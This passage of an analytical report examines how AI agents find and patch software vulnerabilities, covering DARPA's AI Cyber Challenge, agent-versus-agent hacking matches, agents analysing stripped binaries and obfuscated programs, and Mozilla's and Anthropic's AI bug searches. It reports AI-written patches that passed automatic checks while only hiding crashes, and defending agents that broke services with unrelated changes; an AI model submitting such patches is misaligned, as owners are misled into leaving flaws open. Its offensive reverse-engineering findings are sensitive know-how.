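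Seven finalists from a field of 42 teams ran their systems for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems received the source code and the tools to build it. They also received ready-made fuzzing harnesses, so the contest didn't test harness writing, where source code may help most. Challenges lasted 12 hours if they covered a whole codebase and six if they covered a single set of changes.

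| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a bug report is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking a proof, patch or report to the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three, a submission at the deadline earned half as much as an immediate one. A patch had to stop every proof of concept that any team had submitted for the flaw, and the software still had to pass its functional tests. The organisers also multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, and one with 40% lost 13%. Theori, a security company, lost about 16 points this way and came third instead of second.

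### Found and fixed

DARPA first announced, and CyberScoop reported, that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. Those percentages were based on a total of 70 flaws, which DARPA has since corrected to 63 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems found 54 of the 63 (86%) and patched 43 (68%).

These totals combine all seven teams, and no single system did that well. The scoreboard in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* shows that the winner, Team Atlanta, scored about 80 points for proofs of concept. Each proof earned at most two points, so the team found at least 40 flaws, possibly including some real ones.

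DARPA also reports that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. The 24 projects that Zhang and colleagues list contain fewer than 10 million lines in total, excluding comments and blank lines. The 54 million probably includes each project once for every challenge that used it. Wireshark, for example, has 4.9 million lines and was used in seven challenges.

Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same challenges under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63. It found 75% of the flaws in C but only 17% of those in Java. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models. Some of these flaws could be reached only with a correctly structured document or text encoded in a particular way, and the models could work out the required format by reading the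 program's code.

Of those 22 flaws, 15 were in challenges where the systems were given the exact lines that had changed. Anderson thought that identifying new code helps attackers, and here it seems to have helped defenders in the same way.

Reliability mattered at least as much as skill. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the contest, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

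Human reviewers also checked patches from two simple agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, even though all of them had passed the automatic checks. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. In the contest itself, 84% of Team Atlanta's patches were accurate, compared with 32% and 23% for two other teams, largely because those two submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Newer models may do better, but an owner who relies on automatic checks could install a patch that leaves the flaw open.

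The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, of which the teams patched 11, all in Java projects. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, of which 12 were patched. Most of the 25 seem to be crashes or out-of-memory errors, and only two are described as buffer overflows, which are often more dangerous.

### What a fix cost

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compares it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, defines a task as any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, so a correct verdict on someone else's bug report counts as much as a patch.

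The total number of successes must also include repeats. The teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per success, the full $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. If all seven teams had proved, patched and bundled every planted flaw and judged every bug report correctly, they would have had only about 1,400. The real flaws would add some, but not enough to make up the difference. One team's system produced over 1,200 proofs of concept for a single flaw before it crashed.

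Spending per flaw fixed is more informative. The teams patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, at an average cost of about $6,600 each. This overestimates the cost for one defender, because seven teams were doing the same work. Theori spent about $32,000, and its patch score implies that it fixed at least 19 flaws, so each fix cost at most about $1,700. For Team Atlanta, the equivalent figure is at most about $3,600. Neither team's figure includes the cost of building the system or having a person check the patches.

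### The tools afterwards

Each finalist had to release its system as open-source software. Four did so when DARPA announced the results, and the others were due to follow within weeks. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), the money is for teams that show they have used their technology in critical infrastructure.

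The released systems were hard for ordinary projects to adopt. They had run on large clusters of cloud machines and cost hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a small team of volunteers may have one computer and no budget. A follow-up project, OSS-CRS, is trying to make them easier to use. Whether maintainers accept and install the patches depends on how they handle repairs in general.

Attackers can download the same systems and read the same open-source code. They don't need to patch bugs, which earned most of the points in the contest. The contest therefore showed that AI can help defenders who have the source, but it couldn't show that they gain more from it than attackers would.

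### Binaries against source code

A reliable count of distinct flaws is available for the Cyber Grand Challenge's 2015 qualifying round, but not for its 2016 final. In the qualifying round, teams together found flaws in 99 of the 131 binaries. DARPA (2024) gives the corresponding figures for the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal.

| Round | Did the systems have source code? | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
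| Cyber Grand Challenge qualifier, 2015 | No | 99 of 131 programs (76%) | No comparable count |
| AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, 2024 | Yes | 22 of 59 flaws (37%) | 15 of 59 (25%) |
| AI Cyber Challenge final, 2025 | Yes | 54 of 63 flaws (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |

Comparing the rows does not show how source code affected the success rate, because the software was so different. The 2015 programs were artificial and built for machines to analyse, while the later projects were real and some had millions of lines. Comparing the first and last rows would give an increase of ten percentage points with source code, while comparing the first two would give a drop by half.

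The last two rows are more alike, since the systems had source code both times, but the share of flaws found still rose by 49 percentage points in a year. Better language models probably account for some of the increase, along with bigger budgets, looser computing limits, a smaller field of stronger teams and different flaws. Because the share changed so much while source access stayed the same, a comparison across nine or ten years can't isolate the effect of source access.

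The contests also leave out many factors that decide whether real attacks succeed. Most of the flaws were planted in places that the supplied harnesses could reach, and a flaw normally had to cause a crash or some other detectable failure. A missing permission check like the one in Lunary would be hard to score this way. The teams had hours for each challenge, whereas an attacker can spend months on one target. Tests of current AI agents on compiled programs are better evidence about attackers who lack the source.

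### Attack and defence in the same match

Neither DARPA contest gave defenders information that attackers lacked. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) came closer to doing so in *Cybersecurity AI*, with 23 matches on Hack The Box, a hacking-practice platform. Each 15-minute match had two teams, each with one AI agent to attack and another to defend. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator access to its team's machine, while the attacking agent received only the network address of the other team's machine.

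This was roughly white-box defence against black-box attack, except that the two machines in a match were identical, so anything a team learned about its own machine also applied to its target.

| Result | Teams, of 46 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17.3% to 42.5% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40.2% to 67.8% |
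| Defender patched a flaw and kept the service fully running | 11 | 23.9% | 13.9% to 37.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% | 7.6% to 28.2% |

Defenders patched flaws significantly more often than attackers got in. The difference disappeared when a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service running. 46 results are too few to establish the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues describe. The intervals are consistent with a substantial advantage for either side in the third row, and with a large advantage for attackers in the fourth.

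The strictest measure also understates how well defence worked. It counts a team as a failure if the team patched nothing, even if nobody broke in, or if its service went down briefly. Attackers broke into 13 of the 46 machines. The other 33 stayed secure, though many may have done so only because the attackers ran out of time.

The defending agents often lost availability by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Mayhem's rivals had a similar problem in 2016, when a patch could lose them more points than the flaw did. Knowing how a system works inside helps a defender find something to fix, but a hasty fix can take the service down, as an attack could. A bank would normally test a change on a copy of its website first, which takes longer than 15 minutes.

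Two of the seven authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software that the study tested and recommends to defenders. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches weren't fully automatic. To measure how much administrator access helped, the researchers would have needed some matches in which the attacking agents could also log in to a copy of the target. They can't run those matches on the same service, because Hack The Box closed it in June 2025.

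## AI agents working from compiled programs alone

A vendor that ships software without its source code still gives every customer, and so every attacker, the program's complete machine instructions. Withholding the source protects the software only to the extent that those instructions are hard to read.

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular kind of processor. It drops the programmers' comments, and stripping the binary removes the function names. Types disappear too, so where the source has a field called "failed logins" in a customer's record, the binary has a number stored 40 bytes past some address. To make the program run faster, the compiler also copies functions into the places that call them, writes loops out as repeated instructions and changes the order of steps (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*).

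A decompiler turns a compiled program back into something resembling C code. It can usually recover the calculations and which function calls which, but it has to invent names, so a function might become FUN_00130550. Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) point out in *VulDec* that compilation permanently discards information, so no fixed procedure can reverse it exactly.

But compilation largely preserves what the program does. *Behavioral Containment* (Yang and Luo, 2026) relies on this to recognise known flawed functions inside binaries, even though the decompiled code looks quite different from the source. If the source reads past the end of a block of memory, the binary normally does so too. The attacker loses the clues that would help find the flaw, especially when the flaw depends on the owner's intentions. For example, compilation removes a comment explaining that only managers may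 approve refunds.

### Planted backdoors

In February 2026, Grabowski and colleagues at the software company Quesma planted backdoors, which are deliberately added hidden ways into a program, in four open-source network programs. They then tested whether AI agents could find them using stripped binaries and free decompilers. The researchers thought a skilled person could have spotted the backdoors fairly easily. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49%. Models reported a problem 28% of the time when the binaries were clean.

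The newest ranking, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, still has a top score of 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview achieved it with false alarms on 17% of clean binaries, while GPT-5.2 Codex scored 46% with no false alarms. The newest models listed appear to be the GPT-5.4 family, so the ranking is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

False alarms matter a lot to a buyer who holds only binaries. If one program in a set of 1,000 has a backdoor, an agent with Gemini's rates would flag about 170 clean programs and still miss the backdoor half the time. False alarms matter less to an attacker looking for vulnerabilities, who can often test each suspected flaw on a private copy of the program.

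Some failures had little to do with reading machine code. In one task, Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a system command, but assumed this was a normal feature of the program. It never traced the command to its source, a stranger's network packet. The tools also limited the agents. The free decompilers failed completely on programs written in Go, so the researchers excluded Go programs, although a commercial decompiler produced usable code from one of them.

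### Flaws in closed-source products

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from stripped binaries. Anthropic then had the model search the reconstructed code for vulnerabilities and check them against the original binary. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some could let an attacker take down servers remotely, and others gave full control of smartphones.

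This is Anthropic's account of its own product. It gives no counts or failure rates, and Anthropic withheld the details because vendors had not yet patched the flaws. Anthropic did publish cryptographic fingerprints of two findings. Once it releases the matching documents, anyone can check that they existed in April, but not how many failed attempts came before the findings.

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent called SLYP and tests it on 20 components of Windows services that less privileged programs can call. The components had 379 entry functions, which receive outside requests, and 64 of these were vulnerable. All the flaws were race conditions, in which two requests use the same piece of memory at once and corrupt it. The researchers also asked the agents to prove 40 cases by crashing the service.

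| Agent | Model | Vulnerable functions found, of 64 | False alarms | Cases proved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex with SLYP's tools | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| SLYP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Code with SLYP's tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 4 | 26 |

The best configuration of a conventional analysis tool found 35 of the functions, with 216 false alarms. Even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 found 42 when running inside SLYP, though it proved only five cases. GPT-5.4 found about as many flaws without tools as with them, but it could prove flaws only with them.

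SLYP may have missed some flaws despite scoring 64 out of 64, because the total includes only functions that at least one of the agents found or that other researchers had already reported. The scores also take the best of three runs for each component. Microsoft publishes function names for Windows, and the agents used them, so these binaries were easier to read than many other vendors' products. The agents also knew what type of flaw to look for. These advantages probably help explain why GPT-5.4 did so well here but found at most 18% of Quesma's backdoors.

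*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gives agents a harder task. They get a binary from the core of Windows, a disassembler and a debugger, but no hint about where flaws might be. According to the paper, no earlier benchmark had tested agents on unknown flaws in closed-source binaries under those conditions.

The zero-days SLYP found are stronger evidence than its benchmark score, which depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. Lee and colleagues reported 39 to Microsoft, 31 in Windows services and eight in the kernel, although one of the eight duplicated another report. Microsoft had assigned public identifiers to 23 of them and paid $203,000 in rewards. Although Microsoft has the source code and a large security team, outsiders with only the binaries found flaws that had reached its customers. Schneier had predicted in April that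 AI tools would soon be able to do this.

### Reading a program nobody has seen

Finding a flaw in a binary requires understanding the program and recognising what is wrong with it. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested only understanding. Its benchmark, SRE-Bench, consists of 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines of code, that experts wrote from scratch and never published. The work took more than 5,000 hours.

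The researchers compiled the programs in different ways to make 262 binaries, and set six tasks for each. An agent might have to decode a private file format, trigger hidden features of a game, or clean up after a harmless imitation of malware. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the benchmark ranks models made by their employers or their employers' rivals.

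With the usual public safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks for 80 of the 254 binaries that produced a gradable result (31.5%). Claude Fable 5.1 managed 26.9% and GPT-5.5 only 3.8%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced about two months after Sol, completed 149 of 181 (82.3%), averaging $13.50 and 18 minutes per binary. Astra's figure excludes 81 binaries that produced no gradable result, mostly because the model refused on safety grounds. None of its runs on games or firmware counted toward this figure.

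OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their models on all 262 binaries without safeguards or a budget limit. Astra solved 88.0% on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1% and 98.1%. Spence and colleagues caution that the four-attempt figures rely on a private grader to identify the successful attempt. An attacker trying to crash a program needs a grader less, because a crash is easy to recognise.

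How the researchers compiled the programs mainly affected weaker models. Stripping out the names lowered the scores of the four weakest by 50% to 71% and those of Sol, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by 10% to 15%, but did not affect Astra's. Compiler optimisation, traditionally a major obstacle for human analysts, barely affected the four strongest models.

The program's originality mattered more. When the researchers lightly modified a public compression program, Sol and GPT-5.5 both worked out how it functioned from all eight versions of the binary, for $2 to $3 each. With an original compression program of realistic size, Sol solved seven versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at about 9 to 14 times the cost. A vendor therefore gains least from withholding source code when its product is largely open-source code, which models have probably seen in training.

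### Making binaries harder to read

Besides stripping a program, vendors can obfuscate it, which means deliberately making it hard to analyse. Spence and colleagues built 44 such protections. Some keep each part of the program encrypted until it runs, some interfere with debugging tools, and some fetch a key or part of the program from the vendor's server. The scores below are for the same type of build with and without protection. The costs are averages over all builds, and a point is one completed task.

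| Model | Score without protection, of 6 | Score with protection, of 6 | Cost per point without protection | Cost per point with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 |

Every model except Astra scored 0.33 or less on protected binaries. Protection stopped nearly all the models but made the work only about 50% more expensive for Astra. Even keeping part of the program on a server hardly slowed Astra down.

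Fable's sharp drop may be partly due to the limits on the public runs, which ended after 500 steps or six hours. Mythos 5.1, which is presumably the same underlying model, ran without safeguards or limits and solved 54% of the unprotected binaries and 50% to 53% of those with each type of protection.

The researchers also hid a notice in each program, politely asking AI agents not to analyse the program. Capable agents recognised at once that the notices did nothing. In one case, a notice helped an agent find the protected code.

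The JavaScript rewriting tool that Tian and colleagues tested did better, cutting the number of flaws each agent found by more than half. But a vendor can't take back a product it has already shipped, and its protection may not hold up against next year's agents. Carlini and colleagues expect that defences based on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become much weaker against attackers who use AI. They were discussing measures that make exploits tedious to write, but obfuscation works in much the same way.

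Obfuscation can still help while most attackers use cheaper models. GLM-5.2 scored zero on every protected version, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs about 50 cents per binary, scored 0.08. The cheap models that the NCSC linked to the recent rise in attacks probably can't yet analyse a well-protected program, but vendors can't rely on that for long.

### Errors in the recovered code

When a conventional decompiler can't work out part of a program, it usually leaves a visible gap, whereas a language model tends to fill the gap with plausible code. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) measured how often the result is wrong.

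Of 12,133 recovered functions that had passed every test supplied with them, 4.9% behaved differently from the original at least once when run on many more inputs. For one system on one set of functions, the rate was 13%. One function, for example, divides positions into columns, the last of which is narrower than the rest. The ten supplied tests never reached the last column. One system's version passed all ten but gave wrong answers on 30 of 100 new inputs.

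Code that a language model had cleaned up was sometimes less faithful to the original program. On 291 functions from real libraries, output from the conventional decompiler Ghidra compiled 75% of the time and matched the original's behaviour 74% of the time. After the language model LLM4Decompile tidied that output, 90% compiled but only 62% matched the original's behaviour.

Known vulnerabilities could disappear when a language model tidied decompiled code. Liu and colleagues decompiled 287 functions with known flaws. In 25 of LLM4Decompile's versions, the input that had crashed the original no longer caused a crash. This never happened with Ghidra's own output, though only 30% of it compiled. An agent that read only the tidied code could miss those 25 flaws, and a buyer who tested only that code could wrongly conclude that the product was safe.

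Agents can also report flaws that don't exist. In Quesma's tests, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a server would run commands hidden in one of its settings, but the source code only reads the setting as a number.

These errors probably give vendors little protection. Even with LLM4Decompile, the crash disappeared in only about 9% of the vulnerable functions, and an attacker can check the output against the binary. Most of the systems were also specialised decompilers that worked on one function at a time and couldn't run the original. However, the general-purpose model GLM-5.2 wasn't reliably better. When it wrote C code directly from the machine instructions, the crash disappeared in 11 of the 66 functions that compiled.

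Grasso and colleagues looked for flaws directly in code that their own models had recovered. Their best detector had a macro F1 score, which averages performance on vulnerable and harmless functions, of 0.61 out of 1. Only 3% of functions in the test set were vulnerable, and a detector that labeled every function harmless would score about 0.49, so this is a modest result. But these detectors classified functions in isolation, and agents that can explore and run a whole program have done much better.

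### How much of the penalty is left

*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the same agent on the same flaws with and without source code. It used 20 known memory flaws from ten open-source projects. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, found seven with the source, five with the source and general code-review instructions, and five with only stripped binaries and instructions written for this type of flaw.

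The difference between seven and five out of 20 could easily be chance, and the instructions differed. The researchers also compiled the programs without optimisation, which kept the binaries closer to the source. So the result is compatible with no penalty for lacking source, or with a fairly large one.

The two versions that each found five flaws had only two in common. A defender who fixed the five from the source-code review would have left unfixed three that the binary search found. As in Echo's comparison of three models, a defender can know more about a program than an attacker does and still miss flaws that the attacker finds.

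Zheng and colleagues' system, Veritas, found 18 of the 20 flaws from binaries alone. It far outperformed every source-code tool they tried, including one specialised in auditing code, which found six. Some of the researchers work for the security company BynarIO, and the team designed Veritas for this type of flaw. Even so, the specialised tool more than made up for the missing source code. A defender could presumably build an equally specialised tool that uses the source, but many defenders rely on general-purpose agents.

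SRE-Bench's private programs would suit a controlled test of λ, but its tasks don't involve finding flaws. The tasks in the Android comparison did involve finding flaws, but the apps were open source.

Any figure for λ is a guess until someone runs such a test. For the best models working on an ordinary shipped program of moderate size, λ seems more likely to be a small multiple than tenfold. Missing names no longer hold Astra back, obfuscation raises its costs by about half, and older models have already found dozens of zero-days in Windows binaries. In Anderson's model, an attacker can offset a small multiple by running a few more agents.

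Withholding source has also never kept attackers out entirely. A US government catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and Spence and colleagues report that 46.5% of them come from vendors that don't release their source. That figure depends on how widely closed and open software are used and how valuable each is as a target, so it doesn't show that closed software is as easy to attack as open software.

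Lacking source code probably still hinders agents more in writing exploits than in finding flaws. When *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents stripped binaries from before and after a patch, the best agent recovered the flaw in 88% of tasks but exploited it in only 20%. The lack of source may explain little of that gap, though, because writing exploits is harder than finding flaws even with the source.

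Very large programs are the least certain case. SRE-Bench's programs average 17,000 lines, while a browser or an operating system has millions. Mythos Preview and SLYP found flaws in software of that size. An attacker needs only one flaw in one component, but a vendor that wants to find nearly all the flaws has to understand how the components fit together. Source code and design documents may still save a great deal of that work.

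## What defenders have found and fixed with AI and their own code

Firefox is a useful test of what the owner of a very large program gains by searching its source with AI, because it has millions of lines of code and Mozilla has published detailed figures about its search. But all of Firefox's code is public, so anyone with a good enough model could have searched it too.

### Firefox in spring 2026

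In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox for vulnerabilities for two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22, of which Mozilla rated 14 as high-severity. That is about a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports altogether. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calculates that Mozilla had to review about five reports for every vulnerability. But few of the reports that didn't reveal a vulnerability seem to have been false alarms. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found, most of which didn't affect security.

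Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the bug-search system that Mozilla then built on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Each AI agent gets part of the code, is told that this part contains a bug, and has to write a test that triggers the bug. Running the test filters out reports that only sound plausible, which had made Mozilla's experiments with older models impractical. The rest of the system removes duplicates and tracks each bug until a fix ships.

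When Anthropic let Mozilla try an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla only had to swap it in for the model it was already using. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called 271 "an extraordinary number". Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in total that month.

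| How the flaw was found | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other in-house methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outsiders | 41 |

Mozilla's AI system therefore found about four fifths of the flaws, and some of the outsiders may have used AI as well.

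Mozilla gave the 180 high-severity flaws that rating based on the type of crash each one causes, usually without building an exploit, and assumes that an attacker could exploit them with enough effort. An attacker normally needs several flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer. Several of the bug reports that Mozilla published are about escaping the sandbox, for an attacker who has already taken control inside it.

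Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. Pesoli and colleagues warn against concluding much from their age. An old flaw may be harmless or unreachable, and somebody may have known about it for years without telling Mozilla.

Outside researchers had reported several sandbox escapes that all relied on the same weakness in Firefox's design. Mozilla changed the design instead of fixing the escapes one by one. According to Mozilla's logs, the AI agents often tried this route and failed. Attackers can read Firefox's code as easily as Mozilla can, but only Mozilla can change the design to block a whole class of attacks.

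### Later Firefox releases

In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Winning decisively would require the flaws to start running out, and Mozilla's engineers said in the account of their system that they hadn't yet found all of them.

The monthly figures Willison reproduces total 258 security fixes for 2025, or about 21 a month. The number was 25 in January 2026, 61 in February and 76 in March, then jumped to 423 in April.

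Later releases are harder to compare. Mozilla listed 63 entries in its security advisory for Firefox 153 in July (Mozilla, 2026) and 58 for Firefox 154 in August (Mozilla, 2026). Security NEXT (2026), a Japanese news site, counted 167 for Firefox 159 in October.

| Release | Entries | How Mozilla listed the flaws it found itself |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 153, 21 July | 63 | Mostly in three grouped entries |
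| Firefox 154, 18 August | 58 | Mostly in four grouped entries |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 | A separate entry for each memory flaw |

Much of the increase may come from this change in counting, which Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) announced in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. A grouped entry can cover many flaws, as in Firefox 150, where three such entries covered 316.

The 2025 figures, which count individual flaws, are a better comparison for Firefox 159. Its 167 entries are nearly eight times the monthly average for 2025, and they cover only half as much time because Mozilla had by then moved to a new release every two weeks. Six months after the big clean-up, Firefox's flaws were not running out.

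Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026), an article on a Turkish software site, credits OpenAI with reporting 41 of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, including 34 attributed to its Codex Security tool. The July advisory had credited an OpenAI researcher with three flaws, and the August advisory with five. Mozilla had been searching the same code with strong models since February, yet a well-equipped outsider still found dozens of flaws that an attacker could have kept secret.

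Not all of the flaws were new, either. Mozilla maintains some old versions of Firefox, including version 115 from 2023, for organisations that update slowly. The July and August advisories both list internally found flaws that affected both version 115 and the current version. Unless a later security update introduced them, these flaws had gone undetected through about three years of testing, including the search in April.

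The number of remaining flaws could still be shrinking. Models have improved since April and more people are using them, so they can find more flaws even as fewer remain. Rescorla's study had the same difficulty. Mozilla could test this by periodically repeating the April search on the current code, with the same model and budget. It planned to have AI check each change before it goes into Firefox, which would reduce the number of new flaws.

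Results from the Linux kernel also suggest that many flaws remain in heavily tested code. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, published by the security vendor ESET, describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduates at Arizona State University. They compared their results with a press report that Mythos had found 479 kernel vulnerabilities. Using older GPT models, they found about 300. A better workflow raised their total to about 600. Training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000, and they found flaws faster than they could write them up.

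A few students with older models therefore found about twice as many flaws as Mythos reportedly had. That is discouraging for anyone who hoped that restricting the best model would protect open-source software until its maintainers had finished searching it for flaws. ESET's Tony Anscombe thinks discoveries may eventually peak and fall as developers use AI to check software before release, though he admits this may be wishful thinking.

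*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) gives a proof that code can contain infinitely many vulnerabilities. The proof relies on an example constructed for the purpose, so it isn't evidence of how many flaws are left in Firefox.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Through the project, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could search their own code and open-source software. It later added IBM and then about 150 other organisations. Mozilla wasn't a member (Privacy Guides, *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs*, 2026), but got access through its existing work with Anthropic.

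In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms each disclosed about 29 vulnerabilities a month. Afterwards, their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level.

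The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison group. When Mosk used 26 large firms from outside China instead, the increase was only about 40%. Those firms are more like the Glasswing members, but the comparison had to stop in May because some of them may have gained access after that, so it misses the biggest rise.

Design documents should help most with flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The number of these flaws disclosed rose about as much as the number of memory errors, which AI agents can easily confirm with a crash. Glasswing firms could have given Mythos their internal documents, but the disclosure figures can't show whether they did or whether it helped.

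Anthropic also runs its own search of open-source software and reports the flaws to maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a public dashboard.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
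| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The reviewers judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be real. Carlini and colleagues had reported in April that experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Both results suggest that the model's reports are usually sound. However, the 94.2% includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers may decide aren't worth fixing. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this review.

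Whether some of the findings count as flaws depends on what the owner intended. In the public code of Temporal, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, Claude found that a user in one workspace could delete another workspace's tasks. This flaw is much like the one in Lunary.

In June, the security company VulnCheck noted that Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories while its dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but its complaint was fair. By November, the dashboard listed 733 official identifiers issued for Anthropic's findings, though some weren't public yet. It also listed cryptographic fingerprints of more than 7,000 findings, similar to the two fingerprints Anthropic published in April.

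The searches were cheap. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs that looked for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and found several dozen. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per finding. The run that found the best-known flaw cost under $50, but nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. Neither figure includes the cost of checking or fixing the findings.

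### The share fixed

In April, maintainers had patched under 1% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The closest equivalent in November is 1.7%, or 629 patches for 37,966 candidates. By then, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. On 22 May, that share was 6%, or 97 of 1,596 flaws, according to the mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

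The percentage doubled, but the backlog of reported flaws without a known patch also grew, from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

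The actual situation may be somewhat better, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every patch, many of the reports are recent, and some of the unreviewed reports will turn out to be wrong. But at least 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported to anyone. Anthropic considers human review the slowest part of its process.

### Why repairs lag behind

Pesoli and colleagues model the cost of getting from a search to a fix, using Firefox as an example. In simplified form,

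cost per fix = (search + checking + preparing repairs + maintainers' review) ÷ (reports × share that are real vulnerabilities)

Anthropic hasn't published what the Opus 4.6 search of Firefox cost. If it cost between $5,000 and $20,000, each of the 22 vulnerabilities cost $227 to $909 to find. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that an expert would need half an hour to two hours to check each of the 112 reports, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking would add $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability, so it could easily cost more than searching.

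Suppose the search costs $10,000, each report takes an hour to check, and each vulnerability takes eight hours to repair and review, all at $150 an hour. Each fix then costs about $2,400. If AI made the search free, each fix would still cost about $2,000.

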